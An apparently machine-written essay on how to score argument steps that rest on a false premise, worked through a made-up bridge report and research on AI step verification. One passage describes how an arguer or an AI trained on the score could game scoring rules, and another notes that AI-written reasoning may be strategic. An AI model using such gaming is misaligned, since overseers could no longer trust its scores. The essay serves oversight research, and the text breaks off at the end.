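# When a premise fails: how to score the steps that depend on it in AI-assisted argument evaluation

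## The question, and an argument to test it on

In stepwise evaluation, an evaluator splits a long argument into single claims, judges each one, and combines the judgments into a result for the whole. Teachers mark mathematics papers this way, and researchers now use the same method on arguments that AI systems write, with a person or another AI model as the judge. The method doesn't specify how to score the steps that rely on a step found to be wrong. The evaluator could reject them all, score each on its own merits, or choose something in between.

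### Why overseers work in steps

People who supervise AI systems often cannot judge the whole output at once. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that humans can no longer simply check AI output such as complex mathematical proofs, and that a debate between two AI systems may grow too long for a human to follow. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of reliably supervising systems more capable than the people overseeing them. One response is task decomposition, which *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes as repeatedly dividing a task into smaller ones until a person can oversee each piece. Its example is a 2021 project that summarized books with GPT-3, a language model that could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. Arguments suit decomposition because they already come in steps. A council member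 who cannot assess a long engineering report can still compare one of its traffic figures with the official count.

Scoring the steps of an argument gets harder when one step depends on another that is wrong. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) gives an example from a small logic exercise. A language model had to work out whether a string of ands, ors and nots came to true or false. In its second step it misplaced the brackets, so a "not" that should have covered the whole expression covered only part of it. The later steps handled the altered expression correctly and arrived at "true", but the right answer was "false". Are those later steps correct? The paper describes a choice between judging a step's "local correctness" and judging "its global contribution to the final answer". The researchers avoided the choice by deleting everything after the first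 wrong step.

### The parts of an argument

Here, an argument is a set of claims in which an arguer offers some, the premises, as reasons for another, the conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument* distinguishes the argument from the inference, which is the move a reasoner makes from the premises to the conclusion. In a long argument, many claims are both conclusions and premises, because the conclusion of one inference serves as a premise of the next.

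Logicians separate the quality of an inference from the truth of its premises. An argument is valid if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion was false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of a valid argument with false premises: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. The flaw is easier to miss when the premises are true but the inference is invalid. In another example from the encyclopedia, every pope lives at the Vatican and John Paul II lives there too, so he is a pope. When he was pope, the premises and the conclusion were all true, but the inference is invalid because other people also live at the Vatican.

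Many arguments outside mathematics do not aim for validity. Their premises are meant only to make the conclusion more probable, a kind of support that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) sets beside deductive support, so it would be unfair to fault them for not guaranteeing the conclusion. A sensible check of one inference therefore asks whether the premises, once granted, give as much support as the arguer claims. For a premise that the argument does not support, the check is whether it is true. Each check produces a local judgment, which is a verdict on one step alone.

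A dependency graph represents each claim as a point, with an arrow from it to every claim that directly relies on it. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) defines such a graph for AI-written reasoning. Its arrows show what each step requires as input, which may differ from the order in which the model wrote the steps. The arrows never form a loop, so an evaluator can always assess a claim's premises before the claim itself. An error in one claim can affect the claims that depend on it, directly or indirectly.

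Two arrows pointing to the same claim can represent linked premises or independent reasons. Linked premises support a claim only together, so losing one removes the support. For example, "Tom is happy only if he is playing guitar" and "Tom is not playing guitar" together show that Tom is not happy, but neither does so alone. Independent reasons each support the claim without the others. Suppose Tom says he did not go to Samantha's party, and nobody at the party saw him there. If Tom turns out to be unreliable, the guests' evidence still counts just as much. Both examples come from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which calls independent reasons "convergent" premises, the usual term in philosophy.

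*The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2014) traces the distinction to the logician Stephen Thomas in 1977. *Freeman's Syntactic Criterion for Linkage* (Hitchcock, 2015) examines a criterion for linkage on which refuting a single linked premise is enough to refute the argument. In a convergent argument, the claim has independent reasons and can survive the loss of one. Real arguments are not always easy to classify, and *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures* (Yu and Zenker, 2022) still describes telling the two structures apart as an unsolved problem.

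### The bridge argument

A made-up example is small enough to work through by hand. An engineer's report recommends replacing a road bridge, and its claims appear in this order:

- A: The bridge carries 12,000 vehicles a day.
- D: A design table gives the bridge's fatigue life (how long its steel withstands repeated loading) for a given amount of traffic.
- B: From A and D, the fatigue life ends in 2029.
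- E: An inspection found corrosion that puts the main girder below the legal safety margin by 2029.
- F: From B, or from E, the bridge is unsafe by 2030.
- G: Replacing the bridge costs less than repairing it.
- C: From F and G, the authority should replace the bridge by 2030.

A is false. The count was 1,200 vehicles a day, so the report is out by a factor of ten. Everything else is in order: D, E and G are true, and each inference holds once its premises are granted. (The last one leans on an unstated premise, that the authority must either repair or replace an unsafe bridge. Take that as agreed.)

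A and D are linked premises for B, because neither the table nor the traffic figure supports B without the other. F and G are linked premises for C, but B and E are independent reasons for F. The order on the page obscures this, because E comes after A and B but rests on neither of them, and G rests on nothing earlier.

### What the false premise refutes

The inference from A and D to B is valid even though A is false, because the table would give 2029 if the bridge did carry 12,000 vehicles a day. The false premise makes the argument for B unsound, but it doesn't show that B is false. B is probably false, since lighter traffic should mean a longer life, but someone would have to look up the correct count in the table to find out.

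C is even further from being refuted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that finding a flaw in an argument is no ground for rejecting its conclusion, because unsound arguments can have true conclusions. In the bridge case, C also has other support. E supports F without B, and F and G together support C, so the report still contains a good argument for replacement if A, D and B are removed.

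This makes the word "sound" a little awkward. If the report is one argument, its false premise makes it unsound by the textbook definition. If it offers two arguments for F, one is unsound and the other is fine. Counting two arguments is surely the better description for anybody who has to decide about the bridge. It also fits the way independent reasons work, since removing one leaves the support from the others unchanged.

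Evaluators of AI reasoning have had to draw the same distinction. The annotation scheme in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) has separate labels for the final answer and the reasoning. A solution can therefore be marked as having a correct answer with an error in the reasoning, or a wrong answer with no error that the annotators can clearly locate.

### Three rules for the steps that follow

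**Full invalidation** is the rule that every step depending on a failed step also fails. If A fails, so does B. Taken literally, the rule means F and C fail too, because an arrow runs from B to F. On a gentler reading, a claim fails only when it has no intact support left, so F survives because E still supports it. The case for the rule is that once a claim's support has failed, nobody has given a reason to believe it. Anyone about to act on the claim needs to know that, however careful the reasoning between the failed step and the claim.

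Several schemes for labelling AI reasoning take this approach. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) distinguish a mistake made in the step itself from an inherited error, where the step follows correctly but at least one of its premises is wrong. They count a step as correct only if it has neither. In *AudioProcessBench*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) apply a similar convention to reasoning about sound recordings. A later step fails if it adopts an earlier error as a factual premise or actively reinforces the mistaken line of reasoning, but not merely because an earlier step was wrong.

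A cruder form of the rule, the first-error cut-off, fails every step after the first error, whether or not the step depends on it. The first error in the bridge report is the traffic count in the first line, so D, E and G all fail even though they don't depend on it. The cut-off is appealing because nobody has to draw a graph. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) also defends it on principle, arguing that steps after an error inherit it, so their individual correctness is ill-defined and a label should apply to the whole stretch of reasoning up to a given point. That is persuasive for a calculation in which each line uses the result of the one before, but much less so where a model changes course. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) object that AI systems which reason at length often notice and correct a mistake, or start on a new approach. Yang, He and colleagues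 give credit for such steps but still fail the ones that build on the error.

Under **independent scoring**, each step keeps its local judgment even if its premises fail, so in the bridge report only A loses credit. Exam boards have long worked roughly this way. AQA's *8365 NG MARKING GUIDANCE*, written for examiners in England, provides "follow through" marks for correct working after a mistake in an earlier step. Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers* uses the term "error carried forward" for the same idea, and the Scottish board SQA has a special symbol for it, a cross-tick. The practice is meant to be fair and informative, since a pupil who miscopies a number in the first line and then does ten lines of correct algebra has made one mistake, and a single cross shows where. The drawback is that the highway authority couldn't tell from a high score on C whether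 C still has any support.

**Partial credit** gives a step that rests on a failed step a reduced share of its score. The argument for it is that a failed step can damage later steps to different degrees. B has lost its support, but its method is right, and an engineer with the correct count could repair it in minutes. Hitchcock makes a related point that some linked arguments are easy to rescue after one premise fails. A reduced score also suits a judge who suspects but isn't certain that a premise is false. Examiners use partial credit where full follow-through would be too generous. The International Baccalaureate's *Further mathematics paper 2 SL markscheme* tells them to award fewer follow-through marks if an error has made the rest of the question much simpler. Someone still has to choose the size of the reduction, and an instruction to "use discretion" is hard to turn into a formula.

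### What the rules have to achieve

A rule should first of all make the evaluation accurate. The evaluator should accept sound arguments, reject unsound ones, and correctly identify where an argument fails. For the bridge report, that means marking A as false, B as unsupported, and C as still supported by the inspection.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) give a good reason in *FindTheFlaws* to insist on putting the fault in the right place. They argue that most research on oversight has looked at whether judges reach the right verdict and has paid far less attention to whether they found the real problem. A judge who rejects a bad argument for a bad reason may have been lucky, and may not be as lucky on harder questions. One of their tests consists entirely of arguments that correctly call a computer program right or wrong but misidentify its actual errors, so a judge that checked only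 the verdict would find nothing wrong with them.

When a solution contains more than one error, annotators also need a convention for which one to mark. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* describes a physics solution whose second step has a body falling from a height of 2R, where the problem said R. The seventh step makes a separate mistake, which determines the final number. The annotators mark step two, the earliest false assertion. Someone trying to find out why the answer was wrong would care more about step seven.

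The other requirement is resistance to gaming, where an arguer raises the score without improving the argument. The first-error cut-off is very easy to game. If the arguer moves D, E and G to the front of the bridge report, the cut-off no longer applies to them, although the reasoning is unchanged. Under independent scoring, an arguer could raise the average by adding easy, correct steps that build on a false premise. Full invalidation removes that incentive but creates another, which is to state B as a bare fact without mentioning the traffic count, so that the failure of A may never count against it. Partial credit weakens both incentives but does not obviously remove either.

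This matters more for an AI system trained to get high scores than for a student in an exam, who has little chance to study the marking rule, because training can easily push the system towards whatever the rule scores too generously. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that unreliable oversight raises the risk of rewarding behaviour that only appears to be what people wanted. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a strict defence for a person questioning an AI system. The person accepts a claim only if it has passed checks that each have a limited chance of letting a false claim through. Because the system's answers can influence which question comes next, that limit has to hold whatever course the conversation has taken.

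The answer also depends on what the score is for. The simplest use is to reach a verdict. The highway authority wants to know whether to accept C, and cares about the engineer's reasoning only as far as it bears on that decision. Another use is to grade how well the engineer reasoned, and a supervisor doing this might rightly give high marks for B.

When the score is a training reward, it is used to adjust the system that wrote the argument. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes a scheme in which the reward for a wrong solution depends on the share of its steps that come before the first error. Other developers train a separate model, called a process reward model, to score every step.

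In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, and the result may be used as a reward, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). An opponent chooses which step to attack, and one arguing against the bridge report would start with the traffic count. The scoring rule would then determine whether a successful attack counted against only that step or the whole case.

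## Finding what each step depends on, and judging it alone

An evaluator who applies full invalidation or partial credit has to know which steps depend on the failed one. Independent scoring requires the same information, because an evaluator can't check whether a step follows from its premises without knowing what they are. Writers rarely list these premises. An engineer might write "so the fatigue life ends in 2029" without mentioning the design table, and the reader has to work out that the sentence depends on both A and D.

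### What counts as a premise

Mukherjee and colleagues define the premises of a step as a minimal set of earlier steps that makes it verifiable. An evaluator can check the step from those premises alone, but not if any one of them is removed. A and D are linked premises of B, so they meet both conditions.

The definition fits F less well, because B and E are independent reasons for F. An evaluator could drop either one and still check F, so the set containing both isn't minimal. B alone and E alone are both minimal sets, and the definition doesn't determine which to record. Recording only B would leave out the inspection. Recording both wouldn't help under the paper's labelling rule, because B's failure alone would make F an inherited error. The problem probably matters little in school mathematics, where few lines have two separate justifications, but lines in policy reports often do.

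Park (2026), in *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments*, proposes a format that avoids the problem by storing "inference records" instead of bare arrows. Each record lists premises that work together, and a claim with alternative justifications gets several records. F would have one for B and another for E. Each record also holds the source passage that supports it and its review status, so that a person can check the links an AI model has proposed. Park offers this as a research design and reports no experiments on whether it improves review.

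### How accurately models find the premises

Mukherjee and colleagues tried two ways to get a language model to find a step's premises. In the first, they gave the model the question and the solution so far, and asked for all the premises of the next step at once. In the second, they asked separately whether each earlier step was a premise. A twenty-step solution needs about 20 queries the first way and 190 the second.

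The table gives precision, the share of the model's arrows that belong in the graph, and recall, the share of the true arrows that the model found. Both are percentages, for one query per step. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems and MATH contains competition problems. Orca-Math and MetaMathQA are larger collections that developers use for training.

| Model (precision / recall) | GSM8K | MATH | Orca-Math | MetaMathQA |
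|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66 / 89 | 51 / 82 | 55 / 80 | 54 / 81 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81 / 98 | 70 / 97 | 71 / 97 | 73 / 96 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67 / 64 | 56 / 60 | 63 / 73 | 56 / 62 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84 / 95 | 73 / 89 | 74 / 91 | 76 / 91 |
| GPT-4o mini | 73 / 86 | 58 / 69 | 60 / 74 | 61 / 77 |
| GPT-4o | 86 / 94 | 69 / 90 | 71 / 92 | 75 / 90 |

The stronger models missed few premises but added many that didn't belong. At its rates on MATH, GPT-4o would find nine of a solution's ten true arrows and add about four false ones. Asking about pairs mostly made the results worse. On wrong GSM8K solutions, GPT-4o's precision fell from 85% to 68% and its recall from 95% to 93%. The models tended to mark steps that the current step relied on only indirectly, which in the bridge report would mean an arrow straight from A to F.

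Newer models do much better, at least on short problems. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* used 2,417 questions that each take two to four linked look-ups to answer. When the researchers supplied the steps and asked only for the arrows between them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced the whole reference graph for 98.6% of the questions and GPT-5 for 96.7%. Llama 3.1 70B, which also appears in the table above, reached only 77.8%, so easier questions don't fully explain the improvement.

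The models did worse when they also had to split the question into steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then recovered 89% of the dependencies and GPT-5 recovered 81%. On four-step questions, Claude's figure dropped to 81%. A written argument probably falls between these two tasks, because its claims are already on the page but someone still has to decide where each one begins and ends.

### What a wrong arrow does

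If the extractor misses an arrow, a failure stops before it reaches every step that depends on it. In the bridge report, three arrows lead from A to C, through B and F. If an extractor finds each true arrow 90% of the time, and its misses are independent, it finds all three only 73% of the time. For a chain of ten arrows the figure is 35%, so 90% recall is not good enough for a long argument.

A missed arrow also affects how the step itself is judged, before any failure spreads to other steps. An evaluator who checks B against the design table alone, without the traffic figure, won't see where the date comes from and may mark a good inference as bad. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a strict version of this check, in which a language model picks out the premises a step uses and passes them to Prover9, an automatic theorem prover. The paper's list of reasoning errors includes "insufficient premise",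 for steps whose cited premises don't establish the conclusion. If the language model dropped a premise by mistake, the error is wrongly attributed to the arguer.

Under full invalidation, a spurious arrow can change the verdict, because a step fails whenever a premise linked to it fails. Mukherjee and colleagues regard spurious arrows as harmless because an unnecessary premise doesn't stop anyone checking the step, and they are right about the check itself. But suppose an extractor decides that the cost comparison G depends on the traffic count A, which is an easy mistake to make about a bridge. G still passes its own check, but if A fails, G fails with it, and C loses a premise it needs. The report's recommendation then fails, even though the costs are right and the inspection still shows that the bridge is unsafe.

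Some spurious arrows are harmless. An arrow from A to F changes nothing under literal full invalidation, since A already reaches F through B. On the gentler reading, where F survives because E supports it, the arrow does harm only if the evaluator records A as a linked premise that F needs. A shortcut like this does more harm when it replaces the proper route. If an arrow from A to F replaced the one from B to F, a mistake in reading the design table would never reach F. *Diagnostic Analysis* found such replacements in 19.2% of Llama 3.1 70B's graphs, but in no more than 3% of those by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

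*Diagnostic Analysis* measured the effect of these errors on 446 questions for which Llama 3.1 70B had drawn a usable but inexact graph. One method used the arrows to calculate the probability of each answer from the answers before it. Its answer score dropped from 0.657 with the reference arrows to 0.599 with the model's own. Another method only included the graph in the prompt as background, and its score changed by 0.002. Wrong arrows lower the score when the evaluator calculates with them, and full invalidation is a very simple calculation of that kind.

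### The graph describes the text

*Diagnostic Analysis* treats the graph as "an output artifact, not the model's hidden reasoning process". The same warning applies to any graph extracted from an AI system's written argument. In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) note that these written explanations may be incomplete, composed after the fact, or even strategic.

They instead trained probes, which are small linear predictors, to estimate from a model's internal activations which statements in a problem directly depend on which. The probes did best in the model's middle layers. When a model was heading towards a correct answer, they recovered more of the dependency structure as it wrote, but when it was heading towards a wrong one, the recovery stayed fairly flat. In some cases, pushing the activations towards the correct graph turned a wrong answer into a right one. This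 is decent evidence that models represent something like a dependency graph. However, the probes recover the graph of the reference solution, so they don't test whether the steps a model writes down match how it reached its answer.

This hardly matters to the highway authority, which has to decide whether the reasons in the report are good, but it matters to a developer who wants to know why an AI system recommended replacing the bridge. The system might have chosen replacement first and found the traffic figure afterwards, in which case correcting the figure would not change its recommendation.

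### Checking a step against its premises only

Once the evaluator knows a step's premises, it can judge the step without seeing the rest of the argument. Mukherjee and colleagues expected this to help because irrelevant text distracts language models, which also tend to call steps correct. In their baseline, the model read the question and every step so far, then chose a label: correct, mathematical error, logical error or inherited error. In the alternative, the model checked the step alone for mathematical errors and the step with its premises for logical errors. A simple program then traced the dependencies between steps to find the inherited errors.

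The next table shows the percentage of steps that each method labeled correctly in GSM8K solutions with wrong answers. "Own errors" combines mathematical and logical errors.

| Model and what it saw | Correct steps | Own errors | Inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, whole context | 97 | 61 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reference premises | 90 | 75 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises it found itself | 89 | 75 | 58 |
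| GPT-4o, whole context | 96 | 48 | 13 |
| GPT-4o, reference premises | 97 | 60 | 42 |
| GPT-4o, premises it found itself | 94 | 55 | 45 |

The narrower view of the text explains only part of the large jump in the last column. In the baseline, the model had to recognize inherited errors itself, while in the alternative a program worked them out from the graph. If a model correctly finds nothing wrong with the inference from A and D to B and stops there, it mislabels B in the baseline. In the alternative, B still gets the right label, provided the model has caught the error in A. The column for own errors is a fairer test of the narrower view, and it shows gains of 14 points for Llama and 7 for GPT-4o, which are still worth having.

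In the last two rows for each model, the model caught slightly more inherited errors with the premises it found itself than with the reference premises, but it also mislabelled slightly more correct steps. Spurious arrows would produce this pattern by spreading failures too widely. The effect is small here, perhaps because these solutions are nearly straight lines. Across the dataset they average about seven steps, with a longest dependency chain of about six. In a line, most spurious arrows join steps that are already connected. They can do more harm in an argument with many separate branches, like most reports.

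The main drawback of the narrower check is false alarms. On MATH solutions with correct answers, Llama 3.1 70B's step accuracy fell from 96% to 78%, and GPT-4o's from 99% to 92%. Some of this drop is probably indirect, since one false alarm causes sound later steps to be marked as inherited errors. Under independent scoring, the same false alarm would affect only one step.

The reference labels also call for some caution. The dataset, PERL, has 607 solutions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, wrote most of them, and GPT-4o planted errors in some. Another model, OpenAI's o1-preview, then labelled the premises and the errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and disagreed with the premises in 4 and the error labels in 5. Those rates are reasonable for a first dataset, but with only 71 samples, the true rates could be twice as high. The study dates from early 2025, and its models are older.

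The closest later test is in *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), which introduces ReasonDiag, a tool to help people review long AI reasoning. It finds premises with one query per step, as Mukherjee and colleagues did, then checks facts against web sources and inferences with a logic solver. On 13 reasoning traces containing 1,171 checkable sentences, ReasonDiag running on GPT-5 caught 80% of the errors, compared with 66% for GPT-5 with a plain prompt. But only 31% of the sentences ReasonDiag flagged were wrong, compared with 43% for the plain prompt, and its score combining the two measures was lower. The solver flags any small leap or unstated assumption, so these results are better evidence about strict formal checking than about hiding context.

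Chen and colleagues accepted more false alarms in order to catch more errors, because a person reviews every flag. A step with an inherited error keeps its green fill and gains a red outline, so the reviewer sees both the local judgment and the inherited problem. One student followed the red lines back from a final answer to a subtraction in which the model had missed a borrow. An automatic evaluator using full invalidation has no one to check its flags, and with seven in ten of them mistaken, it would reject a lot of good reasoning.

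*VeriCoT* (2025) tries to reduce these false alarms by handling steps that rest on unstated facts, such as that a father is a parent. When the earlier statements neither imply nor contradict a step, a language model suggests missing premises from the source material or common sense, and the system keeps those that are consistent with what came before. The last step of the bridge report would need this treatment because it has an unstated premise. A consistent premise can still be false, so each added premise needs its own local judgment.

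*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) restores the full context at a later stage, when a second AI model receives one proposed error along with the full solution. The model must read the relevant earlier steps and confirm that the problem remains. It is instructed to dismiss objections that drop a condition or attack a different claim, but not to excuse a real error by rewriting the solution. This division of labour seems sensible because the narrow check is good at finding possible errors but too often flags correct steps, and a second reading with more context should help correct that.

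### Labelling the steps after an error

Researchers need labels from people or strong models to test an evaluator, but they disagree about what to do with the steps after the first mistake. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, two of the best-known datasets discard those steps: PRM800K, a large set of human step labels from OpenAI, and ProcessBench, a widely used test. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes the usual format, in which the evaluator returns the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there isn't one. This format saves labeling work and makes scores easy to compare, but it doesn't record whether a later step repeats the error, contains a new one or is unrelated to it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checking, estimates that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong.

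At the strict end, *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) marks a step wrong if it contains a mistake or derives from one. It explicitly rejects the "error carried forward" practice of exam boards, because a competition proof earns full marks only if all of it is correct. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps this way and marked 780 wrong, but the labels don't show which of the 780 contain a mistake of their own and which only derive from an earlier one.

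The rule used by Zhao and colleagues falls in between. It is harder to apply, because the annotator has to decide whether a sentence relies on an earlier mistake or only comes after it. In a check of 200 audio-reasoning traces, two people agreed on more than 95% of the error positions. But two AI annotators had already agreed completely on these traces, so they were probably the easy ones.

The choice of labels limits which scoring rules anyone can test later:

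| Labelling convention | Example | What the labels allow |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing after the first error | PRM800K, ProcessBench | The first-error cut-off |
| Own and inherited errors apart, with premises | Mukherjee and colleagues | All three rules, if each claim has only one set of premises |
| Wrong if derived from an error | Pandit and colleagues | Full invalidation |
| Wrong if it adopts or reinforces an error | Zhao and colleagues | Their own mixed rule |

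Labeling a step's own errors separately from inherited ones is the most useful choice, since a researcher can always merge the labels later but can't easily split them. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) goes a little further by dividing each step into a premise and a conclusion. Its labels for a bad premise include "cascading error", and those for a bad conclusion include "consequential error".

Evaluators also need a rule for mistakes that the arguer later corrects. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* marks the earliest false assertion even if a later step repairs it or nothing depends on it. *OPV* (2025) tells its evaluator to count a step as correct if the solution later revises it properly. Suppose the bridge engineer had written 12,000, noticed the slip two lines later and used 1,200 from then on. An evaluator following *The Answer Is Not the Argument* would report an error in line one, while one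 following *OPV* would report none. *OPV*'s rule is better for deciding whether to trust the conclusion, and the other rule is better for studying how often the engineer slips.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) records both the first fatal error in a proof, which invalidates the proof regardless of what follows, and any recoverable errors, which are local defects that don't necessarily invalidate it. The drawback is that an annotator must also judge how much damage each error does.

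### Whether the judge found the real flaw

Every rule takes the local judgments as given, so it matters whether a judge who rejects an argument has found the faulty step. Suppose a judge senses that something is wrong in the bridge report and blames the cost comparison. Under independent scoring, the judge gets two steps wrong, A and G. Under full invalidation, C also fails, while B is still accepted even though it depends on a false traffic count.

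*When Verification Fails* (2026) uses the term "lucky catch" for a case where an AI checker rejects a wrong solution for a wrong or unrelated reason. On difficult science questions, a checker rejected 75 wrong solutions and identified the actual error in 19 of them. On competition mathematics, it did so in 30 of 117. Across variants of the method, the share of rejections that identified the actual error ranged from 21% to 29%, so roughly three in four rejections were lucky catches.

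In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, reviewers read the reasoning behind a weak judge's correct rejections and called between 30% and 75% of those rejections lucky, depending on the debate format. A rejection counted as lucky if the judge hadn't done the work to justify it, which is a slightly different failing. The stronger judges worked through the problem themselves in nearly every verdict they got right.

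Results from hardware design look far better. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) had AI models review the code that describes a chip's circuits, and 94% of their correct detections named the real defect. The strongest reviewers almost always named it when they rejected a faulty design. Two other AI models graded the explanations, and each favoured those from its own family, by up to 9 points in one case, but a bias that size can't explain the gap between 94% and 25%. The gap more likely comes from differences in the models and the task. The weaker reviewers in the hardware study behaved more like the checkers that did badly elsewhere. They rejected nearly everything, so they were bound to reject the faulty designs too, and some cited defects that didn't exist. Anyone measuring a judge should therefore check how often it rejects good arguments before crediting it for rejecting bad ones.

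Evaluators are worse at locating the first error than at judging whether a whole proof or a single step is correct. Pandit and colleagues scored evaluators by averaging their accuracy on correct and incorrect items. GPT-5 scored 89.7 for deciding whether a whole proof was correct, but 70.6 for naming the first wrong step. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, found a similar gap on artificial logic problems. They changed one step and recomputed everything after it, so that the later steps stayed consistent with the error. GPT-5 classified 86.6% of individual steps correctly but found the first error in only 57.5% of the solutions. For Gemini 3.1, the figures were 94.1% and 82.5%.

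Chi and Wang's results don't quite establish their conclusion that finding the first error is more than ordinary step classification. To find an error at step four, a judge must get four steps right in a row. A judge that is right on 86.6% of steps would do that about 56% of the time if its mistakes were independent, which is very close to what GPT-5 achieved. Much of the gap between judging single steps and finding the first error may therefore be ordinary step errors adding up. If so, better judgments of individual steps would close it.

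The hardest cases are arguments that reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues tested such arguments and found that the best AI model described the real problem in 40% of cases, compared with a human baseline of 26%. The low human figure suggests that experts often disagree about what the problem is, so some of the failures may be due to errors in the answer key. When the researchers used arguments that could also reach the wrong verdict, the best model scored 77%. A wrong conclusion evidently helps the judge by showing that an earlier step must be wrong.

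Asking a judge to label every step, then taking the first one it marks wrong, can work better than asking directly for the first wrong step. When Pandit and colleagues compared the two methods, labeling every step raised GPT-5's score from 70.6 to 76.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 66.1, perhaps because it made the models check each step more closely. Some weaker models did worse with it on a measure that penalizes lopsided judgments, so Pandit and colleagues advise trying both methods on the particular judge.

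## Applying the three rules to the same argument

Suppose the judge has given all seven steps of the bridge report the correct local label. A fails because the traffic count is wrong, and the other six pass. The evaluator still has to decide how to score B, F and C.

### The rules as formulas

Let L(s) be the local judgment on step s, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let V(s) be the value the step ends up with. Independent scoring is the easiest rule to write down:

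V(s) = L(s)

The first-error cut-off multiplies the local judgments of all the steps up to and including this one, in the order they appear on the page:

V(sₙ) = L(s₁) × L(s₂) × … × L(sₙ)

A single zero makes every later product zero.

Full invalidation also multiplies, but only along the arrows. If p₁ to pₖ are all the steps with an arrow to s, then

V(s) = L(s) × V(p₁) × … × V(pₖ)

A premise with no arrows leading to it keeps its local judgment. The evaluator takes the steps in any order that puts premises before the claims relying on them, and passes a step only if its local judgment and all its premises have passed. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for AI agents that publish software. A library passes verification only if the library itself is sound and everything it relies on passes too. This rule suits software because a library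 needs all its components.

To allow for independent reasons, the evaluator has to group the premises into sets, as Park's inference records do. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Sorry to QED*, adopt a similar structure for computer-checked proofs. A step now passes if its local judgment passes and at least one of its sets is intact:

V(s) = L(s) × (the highest value among its sets, where a set is worth as much as its weakest premise)

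F has two sets, {B} and {E}. Each set needs its own local judgment, because the inference from B could be good and the one from E bad. Here both inferences are good.

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) describes a procedure that can reach the same result without listing the sets. Its checker judges each derived claim using only the claims it has already found sound. Once A is discarded, B doesn't follow from D alone, but F follows from E, and C follows from F and G.

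The formula for partial credit comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They train AI agents on tasks such as online shopping, where choosing the right size of a product only counts if it is the right product. If an agent picks body wash instead of lotion, its credit for size and scent shrinks, while its credit for staying within the price limit is unaffected. For a step with a failed step somewhere upstream,

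V(s) = L(s) × e^(−λd)

Here d is the number of arrows between the step and the nearest failed step upstream, and λ (lambda) sets how fast credit falls with distance. A step with no failed steps upstream keeps its local judgment.

### The scores

The table applies each rule to the bridge report, with the steps in page order. "Literal" full invalidation does not count alternatives, so F fails if B does.

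| Step | First-error cut-off | Full invalidation, literal | Full invalidation, with alternatives | Independent scoring | Partial credit, λ = 1 | Partial credit, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (traffic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D (design table) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (fatigue life) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| E (corrosion) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F (unsafe by 2030) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
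| G (costs) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C (replace) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Total | 0 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 3.55 of 7 | 4.20 of 7 |
| Average | 0 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

Changing λ moves partial credit between two of the other columns. At λ = 0, the weight is 1 at any distance, which gives independent scoring and 6 of 7. As λ grows towards infinity, the weight of every step downstream of A falls to zero, which gives literal full invalidation and 3 of 7. In the training experiment that compared values of λ, a moderate one did best. No value of λ gives the column with alternatives, because C is three arrows from A whether or not the report mentions corrosion.

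At λ = 1, this leaves C with less credit (0.05) than B (0.37), even though the inspection still supports C and B has lost its only support. An evaluator could fix this by reducing a step's credit only when none of its premise sets is intact. Only B would then lose credit, and the average would be 0.77 at λ = 1 and 0.80 at λ = 0.5.

Measuring from the nearest failed step also means that a new error closer to a step can raise that step's weight, a problem Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose F contained a mistake of its own. F would drop from 0.14 to zero, but C would be one arrow from a failure instead of three, and would rise from 0.05 to 0.37. The extra mistake would raise the report's average from 0.51 to 0.53. Measuring from the farthest failed step would avoid this.

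### How much of the harshness comes from the graph

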